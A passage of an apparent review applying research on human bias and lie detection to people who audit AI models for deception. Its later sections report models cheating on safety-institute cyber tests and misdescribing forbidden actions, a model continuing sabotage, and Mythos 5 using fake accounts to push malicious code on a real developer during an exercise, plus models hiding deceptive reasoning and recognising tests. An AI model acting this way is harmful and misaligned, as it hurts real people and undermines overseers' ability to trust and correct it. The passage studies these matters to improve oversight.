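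Kahan and Peters replied that the failed studies may have used small, easily recruited samples that don't represent ordinary Americans. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication. The objection about sample size is fair. The original study, with 1,111 participants, had a 16-point margin of error. A study half as large would have a margin of about 23 points, which is larger than the effect itself, so its failure to find the effect would mean very little.

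Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to answer the objection about samples. They tested 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population, after one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was suitable. They reused Kahan's numbers and gave each participant a table about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

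Participants showed the bias, as they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate participants were also more accurate. But numeracy helped by almost the same amount whether the answer was welcome or unwelcome (regression coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110), so the interaction the theory predicts was close to zero.

For gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the result ran opposite to Kahan's prediction. When the correct answer was welcome, less numerate people were 19 percentage points more likely to get it right, and more numerate people only 2 points more likely. This reversal could easily be chance, as could a result for taxes that leaned towards Kahan's prediction, so neither is strong evidence. Across all five topics, this study is the best single test of the claim that ability makes bias worse, and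 its results went clearly against the claim.

Later research hasn't re-established the effect. Yu and Opfer gave 1,000 American adults the gun control and skin cream problems and found no significant interaction between numeracy and politics of the kind Kahan had reported. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) asked people to judge two made-up climate studies. More numerate participants judged the two more evenly, but the results were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much participants' own attitudes affected their judgments. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical paper on how the effect is supposed to arise, also describes the science as unsettled.

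### Prior beliefs can produce the same pattern

Even if the effect were reliable, it might not show that people were defending their side. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2021) argue that differences in prior beliefs could explain the effect. People who reason better may rely more on what they already believe about a topic, without any wish to protect a group. Members of a party share many beliefs, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

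A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a woman with no stake in the gun debate is 80% confident, from what she has read, that bans reduce crime. She assumes that a study will show what bans really do, and that her first impression of a table of results is right 60% of the time. If her impression is that crime fell with the ban, the chance that she has read the table correctly is

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 86%.

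If her impression is that crime rose with the ban, the chance is only

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 27%.

Someone with limited time can reasonably recheck a surprising reading of the data and leave an expected one alone. If she is numerate, rechecking will usually uncover any mistake. She will then get more answers right when the correct answer agrees with her beliefs, and the difference will be larger than it is for a less numerate person. Kahan and colleagues reported this pattern, but she shows it without having any preference about the outcome.

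An auditor who has examined many honest models might recheck alarming results more often than reassuring ones for the same reason. Whatever the cause, she would still overlook flaws in the reassuring results, but the remedy would differ. If she is relying on an outdated belief about how often models deceive, better information should help. If she wants to stay on good terms with colleagues who think the model is safe, better information may not help much, because she would be just as eager to explain it away.

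Kahan, whom Maguire and colleagues quote, answers that the link between people's prior beliefs and their reading of new evidence may be "spurious", because the wish to agree with one's group could cause both. The argument is therefore hard to settle by measuring beliefs. A cleaner test would use a question on which people have strong expectations but no side to defend.

In October 2020, Maguire and colleagues asked 1,500 Americans to interpret tables about COVID-19. One table, which the researchers included because it wasn't political, compared how common a dry cough was among patients with COVID-19 and patients with influenza. On average across the table's two versions, 86% of participants said it showed more coughing among COVID-19 patients, although one version showed the opposite. So expectations can lead people to misread data even when no group loyalty is involved. For the tables about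 masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine, the researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, and no sign that numeracy increased political bias.

Kahan's own data contain a similar hint. A participant of average numeracy and politics was 26 percentage points more likely to solve the gun control problem when its figures showed crime rising with the ban than when they showed it falling. The researchers had not predicted this difference, which is larger than the 20-point effect the paper is known for. They suggested that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban to fail.

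At first sight, Yu and Opfer's results give the argument from prior beliefs its clearest support. When they replaced political identity with people's prior opinions, numeracy did increase the advantage of a welcome answer, even for the skin cream, which is unlikely to matter to anyone's group identity.

But this part of the study is weak. The researchers had not planned the analysis, and they registered the rest of their plan only after analysing data from 429 participants. Overall accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. People who saw the skin cream problem were less accurate when the data agreed with their opinion (37%) than when it contradicted it (61%). Neither motivated reasoning nor reliance on prior beliefs predicts that difference, so something else must have affected the answers.

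Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs, and their results don't fully support either side. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer matched their beliefs, but numeracy did not change this advantage, so more numerate people did not rely more on their beliefs in this sample. After the researchers controlled for beliefs, people were still 8 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Part of that gap may be motivated reasoning, and part may come from prior beliefs that the survey missed, since survey questions measure beliefs only roughly.

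### Ability does little to reduce myside bias

The evidence that ability doesn't protect people from myside bias is older and more varied. In 2008, Stanovich and West, two of the blind spot researchers, ran one of the simplest experiments. They told a group of American students that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About 78% said yes. When they told another group the same thing about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and asked whether Germany should ban it, 51% said yes.

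Students with above-average ability showed this bias as much as the others. No student saw both versions, so nobody had an obvious cue that nationality might be affecting their answer. An auditor reading a transcript from her own company's model is in much the same position, because she doesn't see how she would have judged it if a competitor had built the model.

In work published in 2007 and 2008, Stanovich and West looked for myside bias in students' beliefs connected with their own habits and commitments. Smokers, for example, were less likely than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers were less likely to accept the health risks of alcohol. The researchers found 15 such biases. They divided the students into a more able and a less able group, and none of the biases was smaller in the more able group.

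David Perkins and colleagues found that more intelligent people produced more arguments about an issue, but that intelligence was much less related to how many they produced against their own position. Paul Klaczynski and colleagues gave people descriptions of flawed experiments whose conclusions either supported or contradicted their opinions. People with higher verbal ability criticised both kinds better, but they were just as likely as others to be harder on experiments whose conclusions they disagreed with.

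Reasoning ability does help when people are told to ignore what they believe. One example is the argument "All things that are smoked are good for the health; cigarettes are smoked; therefore cigarettes are good for the health." The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. People with higher ability are better at setting aside what they know about cigarettes when they are told to judge only whether the conclusion follows.

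In their 2013 review, Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak explain why intelligence reduces some biases and not others. Intelligent people are better at setting their beliefs aside, but may be no more likely to notice when they should. Instructing auditors to set their beliefs aside might therefore help the able ones in particular, though judging a transcript is very different from judging a short argument.

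Most of these studies tested university students, who differ less in ability than the general population. That makes correlations with ability look smaller. Stanovich and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that several of the correlations were zero. The narrow range also makes the findings more useful for comparing auditors, who probably differ even less in intelligence than students.

FORRT's *On the relative independence of thinking biases and cognitive ability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the 2008 paper with the car experiment, made by a large project in 2015, and marks it as failed. The entry does not identify which effect the project retested, and the paper covered several biases besides myside bias, so the failure may have nothing to do with the car experiment. Even a failure to reproduce one of the biases would not show that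 intelligence reduces it. The entry is a reason for some caution about the paper, but it can't settle whether ability protects people from myside bias.

The evidence that ability does not protect people from this bias is therefore much stronger than the evidence that ability makes it worse. It comes from several kinds of task and includes the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, although their gun control results hinted at some protection. Across their five topics, numerate people were more accurate, but the advantage of a politically welcome answer was just as large for them as for everyone else. A company should not expect its abler auditors to be any less biased towards a verdict they hope for.

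## Do trained professionals recognise bias in their own work?

Most participants in the studies of intelligence were students or online volunteers who had no training in the tasks, and little depended on their answers. Forensic examiners are a closer match for auditors. A fingerprint examiner compares a smudged mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print and decides whether the same finger made both. She has years of training, her verdict has consequences, and she often never finds out whether she was right.

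Training makes fingerprint examiners far more accurate than amateurs. But examiners acknowledge bias in their profession more readily than in themselves, and some experiments, mostly small ones, suggest that irrelevant information can change their verdicts.

### Bias in the field, but less of it in oneself

*Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 403 experienced forensic examiners in 21 countries about cognitive bias. *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Mental Health Assessment* (Zapf, Kukucka and colleagues, 2018) reports the answers to similar questions from 1,099 mental health professionals who evaluate people for courts, for example to assess whether a defendant is fit to stand trial. In both surveys, fewer people acknowledged bias as the questions came closer to their own work.

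| Where respondents saw a problem with bias | Forensic examiners | Mental health evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic science as a whole | 71% | 86% |
| Their own specialty | 52% | 79% |
| Their own judgements | 26% | 52% |

These figures suggest a bias blind spot but don't prove one. Suppose bias affects a quarter of examiners, and every examiner knows whether she is affected. About 25% would then admit to bias in their own judgements, while every examiner could truthfully say that bias is a concern in the field. The blind spot studies avoid this problem by asking people to compare themselves with an average person. The wording of the surveys may also have widened the gap, as Mandel and colleagues suspect happens in the blind spot studies.

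More worryingly, most respondents in both surveys, including 87% of the mental health evaluators, thought that an expert could reduce bias by consciously setting her expectations aside. Able people can set a belief aside when told to, but an examiner has to work out for herself which expectation is affecting her. Fewer than half of the forensic examiners supported blind testing, which withholds potentially biasing information so that the examiner does not have to rely on willpower.

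The mental health evaluators with more experience were less likely to call bias a concern, both in forensic evaluation and in their own judgements. Those who had received training about bias were more likely to call it a concern. One explanation is that years of practice increase confidence faster than accuracy. Experienced evaluators may also have trained before anyone taught about bias, or they may be less biased. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it collected opinions and did not test anyone's judgements.

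### The same fingerprints with a different story

Itiel Dror, a psychologist who worked on both surveys, has also tested professionals' verdicts. His best-known experiment used a famous mistake. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but Spanish police later traced it to another man.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, recruited five experienced fingerprint examiners who knew of a case in which the FBI had wrongly matched two prints, but who had not seen those prints. A colleague showed each examiner a pair of prints, said it was the pair from the FBI case, and asked the examiner to ignore this and judge only the prints. In fact, each examiner was looking at a pair that he or she had declared a match in a case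 about five years earlier. This time, three said the prints did not match, one said there was not enough information to decide, and only one repeated the original verdict.

The experiment had only five examiners and no control group to show how many would have changed their minds without the story. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) gives a rough idea. Its 72 examiners judged some of the same pairs again after about seven months and repeated 89% of their match decisions. If each of Dror's examiners had an 11% chance of changing a verdict anyway, at least four of the five would do so in about one experiment in 1,500. If the prints were difficult and the chance was 30%, it would still happen only about 3% of the time. So the story probably influenced the examiners.

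That story was unusually strong, however, because the examiners believed they were looking at the most notorious error in their profession. An auditor would rarely hear anything as suggestive. Dror and Charlton (2006) tested the effect of more ordinary information in *Why Experts Make Errors*. They gave six examiners eight pairs each from the examiners' own past cases. For half of the pairs, they also told the examiners something about the case, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime.

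The examiners changed 6 of their 48 verdicts, 4 with the extra information and 2 without it. This difference is too small to show bias, though people often cite the experiment as evidence of it. Even if the information had no effect, at least four of the six changes would fall among the verdicts with extra information a third of the time by chance. The experiment is better evidence that examiners are sometimes inconsistent, even when nobody tries to influence them.

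Other researchers have found that fingerprint examiners can resist the influence of context fairly well. Hall and Player (2008), in *Will the Introduction of an Emotional Context Affect Fingerprint Analysis and Decision-Making?*, gave 70 examiners the same poor-quality fingerprint. Some read that it came from a murder and others that it came from a forgery. About half of those who read about the murder felt the report affected them, but the two groups reached similar verdicts. The examiners knew they were taking part in a study, though, and might be less careful in daily work.

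Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) tested the effect of another expert's opinion in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage of the ACE-V Methodology*. Some of the professionals believed they were checking the conclusions of an internationally known examiner. This made them more cautious, and they gave fewer definite verdicts and made fewer errors than a control group. Amateurs in a similar experiment tended to follow the suggestion, even when it was wrong. An auditor who learns that a respected colleague has already cleared a model might become more cautious or might follow the colleague's opinion, but this study gives some reason to expect a trained person to do better than an amateur.

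The DNA experiment used a sample containing DNA from several people, which is much harder to interpret than DNA from one. In a rape case in the US state of Georgia, two analysts had concluded that they could not exclude a suspect as a contributor. Another of the accused men had testified against the suspect under a plea deal, and prosecutors could use that testimony only if other evidence supported it. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, gave the same DNA data to 17 analysts at another laboratory and told them nothing about the case. Twelve excluded the suspect, four found the evidence inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analysts.

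The 17 analysts disagreed even though they worked in the same laboratory and none of them had heard the story, which shows how much a difficult sample leaves to judgement. Their disagreement is weaker evidence that the story swayed the original analysts, because there were only two of them, they worked elsewhere, and their laboratory may have used different rules for interpreting mixtures. A proper test would randomly assign analysts to hear about the case or not.

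### How much training helps

None of this means that the examiners lack skill. Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy (2011), in *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise*, compared 37 qualified examiners with 37 untrained people. Some of the pairs of prints they judged were true matches, and others came from different people but had been picked out by a computer search because they looked alike.

| | Examiners | Untrained people |
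|---|---|---|
| Recognised a true match | 92% | 75% |
| Declared a match between similar prints from different people | under 1% | 55% |

The untrained participants did worse than chance on the similar prints, while the examiners rarely made mistakes. Intelligence makes a much smaller difference in studies of the bias blind spot or myside bias.

In a larger test, *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person, and 85% of examiners made this error at least once. The imbalance is probably because examiners demand strong evidence before declaring a match, since a false one can send an innocent person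 to prison. An auditor who is equally reluctant to accuse a model of deception would raise few false alarms but miss deception much more often.

The rate of false matches isn't always so low. According to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a study by the Miami-Dade police found false matches in about 4% of definite decisions on fingerprints from different people. Most of these may have been clerical errors.

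These accuracy tests are consistent with the experiments with misleading information, because the examiners being tested knew nothing about a suspect or a confession. Examiners can be very good at comparing prints and still be open to influence when the prints are unclear. Similarly, an auditor's high scores on test cases would be good evidence of skill, but they wouldn't show how the auditor would judge a model after months of hearing from colleagues that it is safe.

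### Philosophers and the order of cases

Professional philosophers are trained largely to examine arguments and look for inconsistencies in their own views. Philosophy should therefore be the profession most likely to teach people to notice irrelevant influences on their judgement.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, using pairs of moral puzzles that philosophers know well. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can save them in one case by switching the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing a man into its path. Most people find the switch more acceptable than the push. But people who read about the push first tend to judge the switch more harshly, so they see less difference between the two cases.

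The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected other academics and non-academics. It even affected whether the philosophers afterwards endorsed general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm used as a means to an end as worse than harm that is only a side effect. A philosopher might think she holds such a principle because of the arguments for it, when the order of two examples was part of the reason.

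The effect was no smaller when philosophers had more time to use their training. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering, and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. Philosophers who said they were experts on these very issues, or that they had held a stable opinion before the study, did no better.

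The second study also used a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200, while another has a one in three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. The wording influenced philosophers, including those who reported being familiar with such effects, as much as it influenced other academics.

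The main weakness of this evidence is that the trolley cases have no agreed answer, so nobody can say which judgements were mistaken. Someone who has condemned the push may also have a good reason to judge the switch harshly, which is to be consistent. But this defence doesn't work for a person who claims to have had a settled opinion all along, and it doesn't explain the disease problem. Participants also reflected only briefly during an online questionnaire, much less than a philosopher would for a paper.

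Auditors also make judgements of degree, such as whether an evasive answer amounts to deception, and they read transcripts one after another. A mild evasion could look more sinister to an auditor who has just read a blatant lie. The philosophers' results suggest that she shouldn't count on noticing this, even if she knows about order effects.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Researchers have checked software developers' impressions of their own work against a measurement. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the nonprofit evaluator METR ran with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on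 each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time.

| | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they had taken 80 minutes when they had really taken about 119. The confidence interval for the extra time runs from 2% to 39%, but even if the true figure was 2%, their estimate was off by 22 percentage points.

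The measurement was based on times the developers reported themselves, so their own records provided the evidence against their impression. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so a developer could not see how long the other way would have taken. Similarly, an auditor who wonders whether her hopes affected her verdict cannot compare it with the verdict she would have reached without them.

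The developers misjudged a tool's effect on their work, but the trial doesn't demonstrate a bias blind spot, because nobody asked them to compare their own biases with other people's. Outside experts, who were not judging their own work, were even further from the truth. General optimism about AI could therefore explain much of the error, even if the developers had no special tendency to flatter themselves. The more relevant finding is that the developers' optimistic estimate fell only from 24% to 20% after they had done the work.

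The slowdown itself is out of date. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. METR considers these data unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for this reason, so the experiment missed the work where AI helped most.

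More recent evidence points to a considerable speed-up. In METR's pilot with a fixed programming task, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the newer model Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others did in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. METR also spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Depending on the method, estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according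 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A developer who felt faster with AI in early 2025 and still does may therefore have gone from wrong to right without getting better at judging. Self-reports may still overstate the gains. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

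METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group surveyed. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for the error it revealed. METR leans weakly towards this explanation, but also suggests that its staff may have corrected too much, do different kinds of work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI is most valuable. The first explanation would be encouraging, because METR's staff evaluate AI models for a living. Pronin's students mostly stood by their ratings after reading about the better-than-average effect, but a measurement of an error in one's own field may be harder to dismiss than a general warning. Testing this explanation would require measuring how much AI really helps METR's staff.

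### No direct measurement of AI safety researchers

No published study appears to have measured the bias blind spot in AI researchers or AI safety researchers. The claim that they have it is therefore an inference from studies of other people, including other professionals.

The existing literature mostly makes the same analogy. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts*, reviewed biases that could affect AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers. For example, they argue that safety researchers may run the analyses that come to mind most easily, and so overlook a more pressing risk. This is a reasonable concern for auditors, who can't find a kind of deception they never thought to test for. But Davies and Roy-Stang infer it from research on other people, and propose experiments to test whether the biases work as predicted.

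In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), an interview study, AI practitioners named their own thinking as a source of bias in AI systems. One participant said, "We cannot talk about bias in AI without talking about bias in ourselves." That is more self-awareness than a blind spot would suggest, but "ourselves" can mean the profession rather than the speaker. Most forensic examiners saw bias as a concern in forensic science, but only a quarter saw it in their own judgements. This interview study can't show whether AI practitioners differ from forensic examiners in this respect.

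*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the closest thing to a measurement, a survey of about 125 alignment researchers recruited mainly through LessWrong. Participants gave their own views on several questions and then guessed what their research community thought. They guessed well about which lines of research their colleagues found promising, but were clearly wrong on other questions. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks) within five years, but thought that most of their colleagues did. They also overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence.

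These errors about other people's opinions show that members of a small, specialised community can misread one another, but not that they misjudge their own biases. Misreading others still matters, because a blind spot can come from rating others too harshly as well as from rating oneself too kindly. Berg and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could ask auditors how much their hopes for a model affect their reading of its transcripts, and how much their colleagues' hopes affect theirs. They could then give the same auditors identical transcripts under different developers' names to test whether those who claim to be impartial actually are.

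## When does experience make someone good at detecting deception?

Practice makes fingerprint examiners much better than amateurs at comparing prints, but it did not stop philosophers from being swayed by the order of two examples. Years in a job therefore do little to improve judgment unless the job gives people a way to learn from it. People who judge whether others are lying seem to learn almost nothing from experience, at least when they only watch and listen. AI auditors have better evidence than a detective watching a suspect's face, but they rarely find out whether their verdicts were right, and the models they check often treat the situation as a possible test.

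### Two conditions for trusting experience

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting an experienced person's intuition. The environment must contain regular cues, meaning signs that reliably go with whatever the person is trying to judge. The person must also have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who often make good decisions under time pressure without comparing options. They expected to disagree about experts, but they agreed on both conditions.

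Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests come back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, but researchers worked out which signs they were using by asking them about particular cases. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Later tests and symptoms show nurses whether they were right.

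Picking individual stocks doesn't meet the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. A trader can therefore see the result of every trade for 30 years without learning to pick better stocks.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients he had picked out and his predictions kept coming true.

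Confidence doesn't show whether someone has met the conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Confidence depends largely on how well the information fits together, even when the information is poor. An auditor with ten transcripts that support the same conclusion may feel certain of it, even though all ten could come from the same faulty test.

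A professional can also be expert in one part of a job and not in another. Financial auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at recognising signs of fraud. An AI auditor might become very good at spotting broken tests, because she can repair a test, run it again and see whether she was right. That skill would not make her good at judging whether a model lied.

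Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, which is only part of an audit. An auditor who changes one detail of a scenario, runs it 200 times and counts the lies is doing an experiment, and the result doesn't depend on her intuition. But she needs intuition to choose which of thousands of transcripts to follow up, and often to interpret the count.

### Catching liars by watching them

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. If half of all statements are lies, an accusation from one of these people is right about 55% of the time, because they correctly call 47% of lies false but also mistake 39% of truths for lies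 (0.47 / (0.47 + 0.39)).

Professionals did no better than laypeople. Across 20 comparisons, they did very slightly worse, by an amount that could easily be chance. Aamodt and Custer (2006) reached the same conclusion from 108 studies. Professionals such as police officers and judges were right 55.5% of the time and other people 54.2%, a difference that was not significant. Accuracy was not significantly related to experience or confidence either. But a later meta-analysis of adults judging children's statements, *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, found a small positive link between confidence and accuracy.

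Experience may bias some judgements towards seeing deception. Meissner and Kassin (2002) showed detectives and students taped interviews in which suspects in mock crimes truthfully or falsely denied guilt. The detectives were no more accurate than the students, but they were more confident and more likely to accuse truthful suspects of lying.

That could mean detectives are quick to see lies, or quick to see guilt. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, separated the two by using confessions, where the guilty person tells the truth. Prison inmates recorded true confessions to their own crimes and made-up confessions to other inmates' crimes. 61 students and 57 police investigators each judged ten confessions, half of them false.

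| | Students | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Believed a true confession | 63% | 64% |
| Believed a false confession | 46% | 67% |
| Correct overall | 59% | 48% |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | 6.2 | 7.4 |

The investigators believed false confessions slightly more often than true ones, so they were biased towards judging people guilty rather than towards judging statements to be lies. Those with more years in law enforcement were less accurate (a correlation of −0.26) and believed more false confessions (0.37). The study did not follow anyone over time, so the more experienced investigators may have differed from the start or been taught older methods. Investigators trained in detecting deception also believed more false confessions than those without such training.

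In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that exactly half of the confessions were false. The investigators stopped leaning towards guilt, but they became no more accurate and no less confident. Similarly, telling an auditor how common deceptive models are might change how readily she accuses a model without helping her tell deceptive models from honest ones.

One reason for these results is that liars show few signs of lying. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) considered whether people look for the wrong signs or have few good signs to find, and found only minute differences between how liars and truth-tellers behave. Many people also have mistaken ideas about what to look for. According to Levine (2018), people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact. In the confession study, participants who only heard the recordings were right 59% of the time,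 compared with 48% for those who also saw the speakers.

Detectives also get poor feedback on their judgments, because a successful liar doesn't tell them they were fooled. When a detective wrongly disbelieves an innocent suspect and presses him until he confesses, the mistake looks like a success. In 1989, five teenagers confessed to attacking a jogger in New York's Central Park, and juries convicted them on the strength of their statements. It took thirteen years for another man to confess and for DNA evidence to support his account.

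### Asking instead of watching

These experiments may underrate professionals, since most didn't provide the information a detective would normally use. Aamodt and Custer acknowledged that people outside the laboratory often catch lies because a story makes no sense, or contradicts an earlier statement or another witness.

Experienced police officers who watched clips of real suspects in serious cases where the truth was known were right 72% of the time, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. That is well above the usual result, but some of the improvement may come from the clips. If frightened suspects give more away, untrained viewers would also have done better with these clips.

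*A Few Can Catch a Liar* reports that two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists were highly accurate at judging whether people on videotape were lying or telling the truth about their opinions. This is hard to reconcile with the meta-analyses finding that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies. When researchers test many groups, a few will score well by luck, so the best evidence of a rare talent would be the same people scoring well again on new tapes.

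Timothy Levine and colleagues offer a stronger reply, having found very high accuracy when skilled interviewers asked questions that drew out checkable facts. For example, an employee might say he was working late on the night some money disappeared. An interviewer who watches his face has only minute cues to go on. If she asks who else was in the office and which door he left by, she can compare his answers with other people's accounts and the door records. Her questions produce new cues, and she soon learns from the records whether her suspicion was right.

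An expert can therefore be good at catching lies, but the skill is in knowing what to ask and what to check. This skill also works better for some lies than others. Door records can show that the employee left at six, but not whether he lied to hide a theft or a meeting he shouldn't have had.

AI auditors can question a model for as long as they like, so their position is more like the interviewer's. But asking for a confession is unreliable. When UK AISI questioned models that had cheated on cybersecurity tests, the models described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of the cases and often presented forbidden actions as permitted, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An auditor will usually learn more by asking the model which files it opened and comparing the answer with the log. This can prove that the answer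 was false, but it doesn't settle whether the model meant to mislead her.

### How auditors find out that they were wrong

An auditor has little chance to learn from her mistakes. If she passes a model as safe and nobody reports any deception after its release, she might have been right, or the model might be hiding its aims well. If the company holds back a model because of her suspicions, nobody sees how it would have behaved in use, so she is unlikely to find out whether she raised a false alarm. Auditing games give her some feedback, but on models that other researchers have prepared.

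Anthropic's risk report cites the company's experience with earlier models. That experience is good evidence only if Anthropic would probably have discovered severe hidden misalignment in those models. It is much weaker evidence about a kind of deception that would have gone unnoticed.

An auditor's feedback can even resemble the typhoid doctor's. Suppose she finds signs of deception in a model's written reasoning, and the developer trains the model until the signs disappear. She sees clean transcripts and concludes that the training worked, but it may only have taught the model not to write its deceptive thoughts down. To guard against this, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al.) recommends that developers keep some sources of evidence out of training, so that auditors can use them as an independent check.

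Auditors also have little time to learn how a model behaves. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Lessons from one model may not apply to the next. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6 and was much more likely to misrepresent its reasoning in its outputs. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. Outside auditors may also not get to test a version at all. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

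Occasionally a model's misbehaviour is easy to see. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

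Few auditors get such direct evidence of what a model will do to real people, and it was still hard to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. So its stated belief that nobody was real may have been a mistake or an excuse.

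Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising the test. A blood test shows the nurse whether the baby has an infection, whereas these two expert teams studied the same incident and could not agree on whether the problem had been fixed.

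### When a model suspects a test

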